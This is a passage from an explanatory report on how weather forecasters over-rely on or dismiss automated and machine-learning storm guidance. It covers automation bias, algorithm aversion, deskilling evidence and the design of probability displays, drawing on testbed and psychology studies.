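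Rare large corrections make it even harder to tell whether edits help. If the mix of gains and losses in the five-storm example continued, it would take about 50 independent storms to show with reasonable confidence that the edits helped on average. One forecaster might need many years to edit forecasts for that many tornadic storms.

### What would justify limiting or encouraging overrides

None of these studies supports a general rule for or against overrides. The best test would measure each kind of edit separately, since a forecaster might be good at correcting a storm's direction and poor at adjusting its probability. For a random sample of storms, researchers would save the forecaster's unaided probability, the automated forecast and each later edit, and score them all against observations that the guidance did not use. They would also record the area covered and the time spent on each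 edit.

Under the cost-loss rule, with the *C*/*L* of 0.25 used earlier, overriding the guidance to issue a warning is worthwhile if more than 25% of the storms involved produce the hazard. Overriding it to withhold a warning is worthwhile if fewer than 25% of the storms involved do.

Forecasters at an office might add warnings for 40 independent storms against the guidance. If 16 of these storms (40%) were severe, the office would have a reason to encourage such overrides. If only 4 were severe, it could reasonably ask forecasters to get a second opinion before the next such override. With ten storms instead of 40, the same rates would be too uncertain to support either policy.

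A firm restriction, such as locking the automated probability, would need stronger evidence than a second-opinion rule, because it would also block the occasional large correction. Researchers would first have to show that forecasters' edits did more harm than good across several seasons, including in storms unlike those in the model's training data. They would also need to repeat at least part of the test after a major upgrade, because the new model may make different errors. Edits to the written discussion need a separate test of whether they help emergency managers make better decisions, since a Brier score doesn't measure the value of an explanation.

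## How over-reliance on a nowcast arises

Researchers can score forecasters' edits, but over-reliance usually shows up in what forecasters leave alone, such as a storm nobody examined or a wrong probability nobody questioned. Most of the evidence on how it arises comes from aviation and other work with automated monitors. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews this evidence and connects automation bias with complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its errors warrant. It explains both largely by where people direct their attention. On this account, a forecaster can over-rely on guidance without being lazy or unusually trusting.

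### When no object appears and nobody looks

At 5:10 p.m., a forecaster is updating warnings for a line of storms in the north of the area. Eighty kilometers to the south, winds are converging near the ground and a new storm is about to form. The image nowcast shows no rain there for the next hour, and ProbSevere has no storm to outline yet. The forecaster concentrates on the north. At 5:40, the new storm drops large hail on a town with no warning.

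Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Inside the Storm*, explain why an image nowcast can miss such a storm. Models that use only reflectivity extend existing echoes, so they can't predict the storm before its first echo appears. Velocity data may show the converging winds a few minutes earlier, but only someone looking at that area would see them. This weakness varies among learned nowcasts. StormScope, for example, also uses satellite images, which may show the growing cloud.

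Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple aircraft simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. The volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions.

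A busy warning desk resembles the condition with the worst results, since the forecaster has many other tasks and the guidance may work steadily for weeks. But looking less where the guidance shows nothing can also be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous storms, a forecaster working alone would catch 80 and the guidance flags 90. A forecaster who kept searching everywhere and caught eight of the ten unflagged storms would bring the total to 98, compared with at most 90 for one who looked only at flagged storms.

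In this example, over-reliance makes forecasters miss eight storms they would otherwise have caught. Nobody may notice, because the office still does better than it did without the guidance. The number would be smaller if the storms that the guidance missed were also hard for people to spot.

### When a confident probability is wrong

In another storm, large hail has corrupted the velocity data, and TORP gives the storm a 75% chance of a tornado. The forecaster has six other storms to watch and doesn't open the velocity display, where the noise would have been obvious. The forecaster issues a tornado warning, but no tornado forms.

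The mistake was skipping a quick check that would have shown the number was meaningless, not the false alarm. A number that is too low can do as much harm, for example when a model gives a 5% probability to a type of storm that was rare in its training data and the forecaster drops a warning that the radar supported.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right. When it did not announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed wrong instructions from the aid, even though the gauges contradicted them and the researchers had described the gauges as reliable.

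Professional pilots have made similar errors. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the other indicators were normal. Some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts as well as novices are prone to complacency and automation bias. An experienced forecaster may be very good at recognizing hail contamination, but that skill only helps if they open the velocity display.

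People can become less careful as they gain experience with the guidance. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first automation failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work. They treated wrong advice and missing advice as separate problems. Wrong advice at least directs a forecaster to a storm where contrary evidence may be visible, but when the nowcast leaves out a storm, it gives no cue about where to look.

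Many forecasters will remember only correct indications when they encounter that first failure. If a product's yes-or-no indications are right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 60% of forecasters who try it on ten storms will see no errors.

### When an early number affects how the radar looks

Guidance can also influence a forecaster who does check the radar. Suppose that at 4:00 the guidance gives a storm a 5% probability of producing a tornado, and the forecaster classifies it as a hail threat. At 4:10 a new scan shows tight rotation of a kind that is eight times as common in tornadic storms as in others. The guidance hasn't used this scan yet, so the evidence is new. The odds of a tornado should rise from 1/19 to 8/19, a probability of about 30%.

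But suppose the forecaster moves only halfway, to about 17%. With the 25% threshold used earlier, they don't warn, although they would have if they had adjusted fully. Psychologists call this anchoring, or adjusting too little from a starting value. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, even though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

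A tornado probability is relevant, so forecasters can reasonably start from it. The error is adjusting too little from there. Seeing the number early may also change what they think the radar shows, which is harder to detect. An ambiguous patch of velocity data could look like noise to a forecaster who has just seen 5% and like rotation to one who has just seen 60%.

Nobody has measured anchoring in the forecaster experiments described so far. In the 2017 testbed, forecasters typically made small changes to the automated probabilities. This could reflect anchoring, but it could equally mean that they agreed with the probabilities. A simple test would be to show half the forecasters the probability before the radar and the other half the radar first, then compare the two groups' final probabilities.

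### When a predicted image looks like radar

At 6:00 p.m., a forecaster loops an hour of radar followed by 90 minutes of predicted images in the same colors. The predicted image for 7:15 shows an intense core directly over a stadium. The forecaster tells the stadium's emergency manager to expect the worst of the storm then, but the core passes 25 km to the north. A line of storms was likely to cross the area, but its exact path was not predictable 75 minutes ahead.

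Such images look real partly because developers train the models to make them look real. In *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained one such model, DGMR. One network learns to distinguish single generated images from real ones, another does the same for sequences, and DGMR learns to generate images that both classify as real. Training also penalizes differences between the average of the model's predictions and the rain that fell at each point.

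With only the two networks that score realism, the model was about as accurate as a forecast that leaves the rain where it is. Adding the third part made it much better at placing the rain. So how realistic an image looks is a poor guide to whether the rain is in the right place.

### What the preference tests measured

DGMR's developers also asked 56 forecasters from the Met Office's operations center to compare it with two other methods. One was PySTEPS, a widely used system that mainly moves existing rain along with the estimated wind. The other was a neural network whose images grew blurry with time. Each forecaster ranked the three methods on 20 cases of medium or heavy rain, without knowing which was which. They put DGMR first in 88% of the medium-rain cases and 89% of the heavy-rain ones.

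In follow-up interviews with a fifth of the participants, forecasters criticized PySTEPS for misplacing rain and making it too intense. They found the neural network's images bland and unrealistic but said it covered about the right area. They praised DGMR's detail and how it represented the risk.

The comparison was carefully run, and forecasters had good reasons for their preference. But it can't demonstrate the model's value for decisions, though Ravuri and colleagues say it does, because the forecasters made no decisions. They judged the predictions with the observed rain at 30, 60 and 90 minutes shown beside them. At a warning desk, they would have had to decide before seeing any of those observations.

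A ranking also doesn't measure how good the top-ranked nowcast is. Suppose a nowcast is the best of three in 88% of cases but puts the heaviest rain over the right town in only 40%. A forecaster could rank it correctly every time and still rely on it far too much.

NowcastNet's developers published a similar test in 2023, in which 62 meteorologists from across China ranked NowcastNet first in 71% of cases against competitors that included DGMR. In part of the test, the meteorologists didn't see the rain that followed, which is closer to real forecasting. But they were choosing among images rather than deciding whether to warn, so the test can't show whether they would have rejected a bad NowcastNet forecast.

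The models that forecasters prefer can also score poorly on accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues compared models on American storms, DGMR and NowcastNet had the two lowest average critical success indexes of the ten models that used reflectivity alone, at 0.376 and 0.380. The best scored 0.444. Qiu and colleagues were promoting their own model, however, and this score can favor blurry images over sharp ones that are slightly out of place. NowcastNet was also close to the best on the most intense echoes. The comparison shows that the choice of best model depends on the measure, not that the forecasters chose badly. Forecasters can't tell from either the rankings or the scores when to believe a particular image.

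### When radar and nowcast share a bad input

A slow storm sits over a small creek. It contains a lot of hail, which reflects the radar beam strongly, so the radar overestimates the rain at 3 inches in an hour. A nearby rain gauge, which nobody checks, has recorded 1.1 inches. A machine-learning nowcast starts from the same reflectivity and predicts another 2 inches. A flood model uses the same rainfall estimate and predicts that the creek will overflow. The forecaster sees that the three products agree and issues a flash flood warning.

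If three independent products each had a 20% chance of being badly wrong, all three would be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But if one bad rainfall estimate causes all the errors, all three are wrong together 20% of the time. The forecaster feels almost certain because the products agree, even though they all rely on the same measurement.

Some participants in the 2021 evaluation came close to this mistake when they felt reassured that TORP and NMDA agreed. Here, unlike in the other routes to over-reliance, the forecaster does check the guidance, but against evidence that contains the same error. Looking longer at the radar won't help much unless the forecaster recognizes the hail problem or consults a source that doesn't use the radar.

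### What the evidence shows about forecasters

In testbed studies, warning forecasters showed some signs of these problems. They lacked time for radar when they had many automated objects to maintain, and they relied more on automated probabilities for lightning, an unfamiliar hazard.

None of these studies gave some forecasters deliberately wrong machine-learning guidance and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who had no guidance. The flash-flood experiment with automated polygons wasn't designed to detect over-reliance either, so we don't know how often it happens at a warning desk. Each of the five routes could plausibly affect forecasters, judging by their tasks and by experiments in other occupations, but the error rates from those experiments don't carry over to forecasting.

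Forecasters might do better than the students and pilots, because they often start from base data and know that guidance can fail. But radar is often ambiguous, unlike the gauges in a flight simulator, so a forecaster who checks it may still miss the error.

### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Over months or years, reliance on guidance might also weaken the skills that forecasters need to catch its errors. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) is the best-known early warning about this. Snellman, who headed scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region, was worried about computer guidance for rain, temperature and airport weather, mostly for the next day or two. A forecaster could come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge. Snellman called this habit "meteorological cancer"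 because it was spreading slowly.

Snellman thought incentives were partly to blame. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right. Following the guidance can therefore be a forecaster's safest choice, even when they have good evidence against it. He also doubted that a forecaster who accepted guidance on ordinary days could take over in a crisis, and compared this to asking an athlete to perform in big games without practice.

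His evidence was weaker than his wording implied. Forecast quality in Chicago had slipped over six years and then recovered. He suggested that forecasters had become reluctant to deviate from guidance, but admitted that he needed more information. He joked that the same graph could credit an improvement after 1951 to his own departure from the Chicago office. National forecasts had stopped improving after 1969, and he thought this was partly because the computer models had stopped improving much.

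A program he helped run offers better evidence. From December 1975, the Western Region compared each office's rain probabilities with the automated guidance every week and ranked the offices by how much they improved on it. That winter, forecasters issued the region's best rain probabilities up to then, and they improved on the guidance for the later forecast periods by the largest margin on record.

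If the program caused this, many forecasters still had the skill but had not been using it. A habit that changes within one winter is a much less serious problem than lost ability. But there was no comparison region, and Snellman attributed some of the success of the top-ranked office, San Francisco, to its satellite loops. He was also openly campaigning for a strong human role.

Later results complicate his argument. Baars and Mass (2005) compared official forecasts with automated guidance at 29 American locations over a year. A simple average of guidance from several models matched or beat the forecasters overall on temperature and rain. Forecasters who edit the guidance less may be responding sensibly to its accuracy, so a shrinking human contribution doesn't prove that their skill has declined. The comparison doesn't answer Snellman's point about practice, though, because average accuracy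 is weak evidence of how forecasters cope on days when the guidance fails. To measure loss of skill, researchers have to test forecasters without the guidance.

### Performance without AI in colonoscopy

Such a test exists for doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. The doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

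Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which had changed somewhat between the two periods.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors were exposed to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and remaining differences between patients as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that over-reliance was partly responsible, but this was speculation. The doctors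 may have lost skill, or may only have become less attentive on days when the AI was off.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

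The Norwegian doctors no longer had AI in the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. The two studies' results may also differ less than they seem to, because a modest decline would fit both. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with an interval from 11% to 47%.

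These results are a reason to measure how well forecasters perform without guidance, but they aren't enough to predict what the measurement would show. The doctors found something in about a quarter of their patients, which gave them regular practice. A forecaster may go a year without a tornado, so their skills might fade faster. On the other hand, forecasters still look at radar throughout a shift, even when guidance is available.

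### Whether staff losses have increased dependence

The National Weather Service lost more than 500 employees in 2025 through dismissals, early retirements and buyouts, and some offices could no longer staff every night shift. The agency later began hiring again. A staff shortage could increase over-reliance, because each forecaster would have more storms to watch and fewer colleagues to catch a mistake, and people monitor automation poorly under these conditions.

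But none of the forecaster experiments described here compared reliance before and after the staff losses. A short-staffed office can also hand its warnings to a neighboring office or put off less urgent work, so the number of storms per forecaster may not rise. Forecasters with less time for training might even use new guidance less.

A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because ProbSevere version 3 entered routine use in August 2025. If forecasters followed it more often than the old version, they may have done so because it was better. A more useful study would compare offices that lost many staff with offices that lost few, where both groups used the same version of the guidance and had similar numbers of storms. It would also have to record how often forecasters followed the guidance when it was wrong, because heavier use alone isn't over-reliance.

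## Why forecasters dismiss useful guidance

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and ignore guidance that would have improved their decision. This can begin as a reasonable decision not to act on every alert, because tornadoes are so rare that most alerts from even a good detector can be false.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 storms produce a tornado. A detector flags 8 of those 10, along with 50 of the other 990. It has caught 80% of the tornadic storms and wrongly flagged only about 5% of the rest. But because storms without tornadoes are 99 times as common, only 8 of its 58 alerts, or 14%, are right.

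An alert is still informative, since it raises the probability of a tornado from 1% to 14%. But 14% is below the *C*/*L* of 0.25 used earlier, so an alert alone does not justify a warning.

Now suppose the forecaster checks the velocity data for every flagged storm and finds tight rotation near the ground in 6 of the 8 tornadic storms and 5 of the 50 others. A flagged storm with tight rotation has a 6 in 11 chance of a tornado, which is well above the threshold. Counting each warning as a cost of 1 and each unwarned tornado as a loss of 4, the forecaster's options compare as follows:

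| Response to the 58 alerts | Warnings | Flagged tornadoes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Warn for them all | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Check each one, warn if rotation is tight | 11 | 2 | 19 |

Ignoring every alert is better than warning for every alert, but checking each one is better still. This assumes that the forecaster has time to check and wouldn't have noticed the same storms without the alerts. If they would have noticed them, ignoring the alerts would do no harm. At a minute each, the 58 checks take about an hour in total. That is easy to fit into a quiet season, but checking is harder when a dozen alerts arrive in half an hour.

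Forecasters can get into the habit of ignoring alerts because long runs of false ones are common. If the alerts are independent, nearly a quarter of forecasters will see ten false alerts in a row. A forecaster who then stops checking alerts will rarely find out that a later one was right, unless a tornado report comes in.

The habit does the most harm during an outbreak. If 10 of 100 storms are tornadic and the detector's hit and error rates stay the same, it will flag 8 of those 10 and only 4 or 5 of the other 90. Almost two-thirds of the alerts are now right, so the forecaster could reasonably warn on an alert alone.

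The old Tornado Detection Algorithm performed much better in the central Oklahoma outbreak of 3–4 May 1999 than it did overall. *Environmental and signal processing conditions that negatively impact the performance*, by Zittel, Lee and colleagues, reports a probability of detection of 85% and a false alarm ratio of 13% for the outbreak, compared with 43% and 48% overall. A higher base rate of tornadoes can explain only part of the improvement, because it reduces the share of alerts that are false but doesn't raise the share of tornadoes detected. The rotation that day was probably also stronger and easier to detect.

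### How other operators respond to false alarms

False alarms can make people ignore true alarms or respond to them slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) explains that designers usually set a low threshold for alerts because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. The operator may then ignore so many alerts that the person and the machine together do worse.

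A high false alarm rate doesn't always lead people to dismiss alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with higher false alarm rates weren't more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

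The facilities may have differed in other ways, but the early responses suggest an explanation. The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they didn't depend on the alert to notice a problem. A forecaster closely following a single rotating storm is in a similar position, but a forecaster with twenty storms may first learn of a threat from the alert, so ignoring it would do more harm. Forecasters also get poorer feedback than controllers, because a tornado in open country may go unreported, leaving nothing to show that the alert was right.

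False alarms from one product might also affect how people respond to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which covers 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace, warns that controllers could start to disregard other alarms too if the false ones sound the same. Forecasters who distrust one algorithm's icons might likewise come to distrust another's.

### The reputation of earlier radar algorithms

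Many forecasters formed their opinion of automated detection long before machine learning arrived. In a comparison on 31 tornadoes, the algorithm that preceded the Tornado Detection Algorithm raised no false alarms but detected only about 3% of the tornadoes. The Tornado Detection Algorithm detected far more but also raised many more false alarms.

Lowering the older algorithm's thresholds didn't necessarily help. In one case that Vasiloff analyzed, the lower settings produced two detections, both probably false. The algorithm also missed a confirmed tornado whose rotation was well above even the default threshold, because the rotation was too far from the larger circulation that another algorithm had detected. A forecaster who saw this would have had reason to distrust the algorithm both when it issued an alert and when it didn't.

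Algorithms for detecting mesocyclones, the larger rotating updrafts within storms, had the same trade-off. Lee, who worked at the radar network's support facility, wrote that forecasters wanted to know about circulations that might produce tornadoes but needed to avoid being distracted by false alarms.

Some "false" detections were also useful because they marked real rotation, which is worth watching even though it didn't produce a tornado. Others came from bad data, and forecasters can discard those. Counting both as errors makes an algorithm look less useful than it is for prompting forecasters to examine a storm.

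By 2019, many forecasters had given up on the mesocyclone algorithm. Sandmæl and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of 35 participants in that year's six-week testbed didn't use it at work. Their main reasons were its false alarms, official training that encouraged them to rely on base data when issuing warnings, and a large table of detections that they couldn't move out of the way. Forecasters might also have ignored a more accurate algorithm if the training and table had stayed the same.

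TORP could get the same reputation, although the 2021 participants clearly preferred it to the old tornado algorithm. At a threshold of 50%, its false alarm ratio is 50%, close to the 48% that Zittel and colleagues give for the old algorithm, though the datasets differ and the two figures are only roughly comparable. A forecaster who judged TORP only by its false alarms could easily overlook that it detects many more tornadoes than the old algorithm, which missed most of them in larger tests.

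### Losing confidence after an algorithm makes a mistake

People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with nearly 2,400 participants, who were students, other laboratory volunteers and people online. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications.

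One group of participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results. A second group made 15 predictions themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, although it was more accurate and therefore the better choice. This was true even of those who had watched it outperform them. Participants who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, on average, compared with about 3 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. In another task, which involved ranking states by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice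 as large as the model's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

Forecasters may dismiss useful guidance partly because they expect too much of it. Participants who hadn't seen any predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. A forecaster who expects nearly every storm with a 60% probability to produce a tornado will be similarly disappointed, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

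Like these participants, warning forecasters see guidance fail repeatedly and can fall back on their own judgment. But the participants had no information that the model lacked, and they had to choose one method for a whole set of predictions. Forecasters have spotter reports and earlier scans that a model may not use, and they can follow the model for one storm and ignore it for the next. Some decisions in a warning office that look like algorithm aversion could therefore be good judgment.

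### Accepting an algorithm that people can adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. In one experiment, 288 people predicted students' percentile ranks on a math test. They knew the model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

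The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, 71% chose one they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only 2. People who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used it.

This suggests that small edits like those in the 2017 PHI testbed might make forecasters more willing to keep using the guidance, even if the edits do little to improve accuracy scores.

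However, limiting edits to a few points would be risky in warning work, because the most valuable correction may be very large. Unlimited freedom to edit also has drawbacks. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people replace 10 of the model's 20 predictions in the airline task, 77% chose to use the model, but they did no better overall than people who weren't allowed to change anything.

### When people prefer advice from an algorithm

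*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found a preference for algorithms instead. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. In another experiment, 66% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than their own.

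These results are compatible with the aversion experiments, because none of the participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. People may be willing to follow an algorithm until they see it make mistakes.

Forecasters using a new nowcast without a local record are in a similar position to participants in the appreciation experiments. Forecasters who read about unfamiliar products during interviews mostly came to trust them more. Time pressure could also increase reliance on the algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. Forecasters whose product has produced conspicuous false alarms for several seasons are closer to participants in the aversion experiments.

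Expertise seems to reduce the preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 online participants on four estimates, three of them forecasts of business or political events. The professionals gave less weight to advice than the online participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate when the advice came from an algorithm.

*Algorithm Augmented Work* and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) both cite this research in describing experts as especially averse to algorithms. But the professionals also heavily discounted advice from people, so they may have been reluctant to take any advice. The accuracy result is also based on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advised probability was 12% for an event that then happened. A forecaster who ignores TORP might be equally slow to accept a colleague's suggestion, and a better explanation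 of the model wouldn't change that.

### Who answers for the warning

The participants in these experiments risked losing a few dollars, whereas a warning forecaster is accountable for a decision that affects people's safety. The consequences depend on the type of error. After a missed tornado, people may be dead or injured, and others will review the radar data to find out why there was no warning. False alarms also bring complaints, but emergency managers and broadcasters have indicated in surveys that they can tolerate more of them in return for longer lead times.

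If forecasters fear a miss more than a false alarm, they will probably be more reluctant to follow low probabilities than high ones. Suppose TORP gives a storm a 5% probability of a tornado, but the velocity data look slightly suspicious. A forecaster who trusts the 5% will have to explain a miss if a tornado forms, while one who warns anyway risks only a false alarm. The forecaster could therefore dismiss an accurate low probability and think of this as being careful.

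Forecasters may also dismiss guidance because a false warning based on it can be hard to defend to colleagues. If a warning based on clear rotation in the velocity data proves false, the forecaster can show colleagues an image that would have persuaded most of them. A warning based mainly on a 60% probability is harder to defend if the rotation looked weak and nobody can explain how the model produced the number. People outside the office might be unsympathetic too. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study by Shaffer and colleagues (2013), which found that people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person.

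Snellman saw the opposite pressure in the 1970s, when forecasters risked criticism for departing from the guidance. In both situations, the customary choice is safest for the forecaster. If an office began to expect forecasters to follow TORP, fear of blame could lead them to over-rely on it rather than dismiss it. Testbeds can't show how strong these pressures are, because forecasters there don't issue real warnings or have to answer for misses.

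### When caution is justified

Forecasters often have good reasons to doubt an automated detection, and some come from knowing how radar fails. A Doppler radar can measure wind speed directly only up to a limit. If the limit is 50 knots, a 60-knot wind blowing away from the radar first appears as a 40-knot wind blowing toward it. Software normally corrects this, but when it fails, false inbound winds can appear next to real outbound ones and look like violent rotation. An algorithm may flag this pattern as a possible tornado, but an experienced forecaster may recognize the error from its shape.

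Local knowledge can be just as useful. A forecaster may know that a particular ridge regularly produces false echoes, or that a spotter who has just called is unusually reliable. Experts in other occupations also use information that their algorithms lack. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions in a trial of algorithm-assisted college advising plausibly drew on such information. Not every departure from an algorithm is therefore prejudice, though the advisers may still have judged some cases wrongly.

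Caution is also reasonable when a storm is unlike most of those in the model's training data. TORP's results are weaker in the western United States, so forecasters there have reason to want more evidence. That doesn't justify ignoring TORP altogether, since even a less accurate model may flag a storm that nobody has examined.

A justified doubt should be specific to the storm at hand and change when the evidence does. If TORP shows 60% at 4:05 and the forecaster sees a failed velocity correction, it is sensible to set the number aside. If the 4:10 scan is clean, the rotation is still there and TORP still shows 60%, that reason no longer applies. A forecaster who continues to ignore the number because "that algorithm always overdoes it" is relying on the algorithm's reputation, which may have come from an older product.

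## How to display probabilities, uncertainty and reasons

A forecaster who doubts the guidance for a storm needs to find the reasons for it on the screen, usually within seconds. The display also affects how forecasters read probabilities they don't doubt. The same 30% can look alarming or negligible depending on its color, the area it covers and what appears beside it.

| Display | What a forecaster can judge quickly | Error it invites |
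|---|---|---|
| Storm outline colored by probability | Which storm to examine first | Reading probability as intensity, or a color change as a warning threshold |
| Trend over time | Whether the threat is growing | Treating repeated output from one model as independent confirmation |
| Map of the chance of exceeding a threshold | Where the threat is concentrated | Comparing probabilities that refer to areas of different sizes |
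| Individual ensemble members | How much the possible outcomes differ | Fixing on a single member, often the worst |
| Read-out of the model's inputs | Whether an input looks wrong | Treating a typical value as evidence of danger |
| Explanation graphic | Which inputs moved the probability | Taking the explanation as proof that the probability is right |

Most of these errors are inferences from how the displays work. Researchers have measured a few of them, mainly in students.

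### What a storm outline means

Radar displays commonly use red for the most intense echoes. If the guidance also uses red for high probabilities, a storm with an 80% chance of 1-inch hail will look worse than one with a 30% chance of 3-inch hail, although the second may be more dangerous.

The outline can also mislead, because products define it differently. ProbSevere draws it around a storm already on the radar. WoFS-ML-Severe, a set of machine-learning models that converts output from the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) into probabilities of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind, draws it around a storm's possible future positions. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The software marks where each of 18 simulations has a strong updraft during a 30-minute period. It then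 counts how many simulations have a storm at each point and groups neighboring points into one region. A model then uses 113 predictors to estimate the chance of a severe weather report somewhere in that region.

A large outline may therefore mean that the simulations disagree about where the storm will go, but a forecaster might take it to mean a large storm. The probability also applies to the whole region inside the outline. If a storm has a 60% chance of producing hail somewhere in that region, and the hail would fall on 5% of the area, a typical point inside has only about a 3% chance of hail. Flora, Potvin and colleagues call the 60% an "event probability", as opposed to a "spatial probability", the chance of something happening within a set distance of a given point.

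### A probability chart for wind advisories

*The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts* (Joslyn, Pak and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a chart of probabilities improves yes-or-no decisions. The ten participants were atmospheric science students, seven of them graduate students, who had completed basic instruction in forecasting but were not working forecasters.

Each student used archived weather data from four days to decide when to post advisories for winds above 20 knots at four places in the Puget Sound region, up to about two days ahead. For two of the days, they also had a color-coded chart showing what share of 17 conventional weather simulations produced winds that strong. None of the guidance used machine learning.

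| Probability on the chart | Advisories posted without the chart | Advisories posted with the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 23% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 81% | 88% |

The chart moved decisions in the right direction at both extremes, and its effect differed between them by a statistically significant amount. Over all probabilities, false alarms fell from 28% of cases to 15%. But the published counts imply that students caught slightly fewer of the high winds with the chart (66%) than without it (71%). With the *C*/*L* of 0.25 used earlier, the average cost per case still falls from 0.89 to 0.79 times the cost of an advisory. The gain is modest, and the data come from only ten people and four days of weather.

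The chart may have made decisions worse when it showed a 10–30% chance of high winds. High winds occurred in about 32% of those cases, so someone with a 25% threshold should generally have posted an advisory, but the students posted fewer advisories with the chart than without it. Even a clear display will mislead people where its probabilities are too low.

Joslyn and colleagues compared how often students posted an advisory with the probability they were given, as if a 20% chance should lead to an advisory 20% of the time. That standard is wrong for a yes-or-no decision, because someone with a fixed threshold should post an advisory every time the probability is above it and never when it is below.

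The colors made such a threshold hard to apply. The chart used purple for 10–30% and blue for 30–50%, so 11% and 29% looked identical while 29% and 31% looked different. A forecaster with a 25% threshold couldn't tell from purple alone whether to post. They might instead use the change from purple to blue as the threshold because it is easy to see.

Students also disagreed about which range the chart showed in 26 of 128 combinations of place and time. The chart didn't mark the four places, and some color boundaries were hard to distinguish. The researchers left these 26 cases out of the comparison, so the results show the benefit of the chart only where people could read it. They also made the students write down the chart's values because several people in a pilot had ignored it, which a forecaster on shift could also do.

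### Two ways to draw the same flood map

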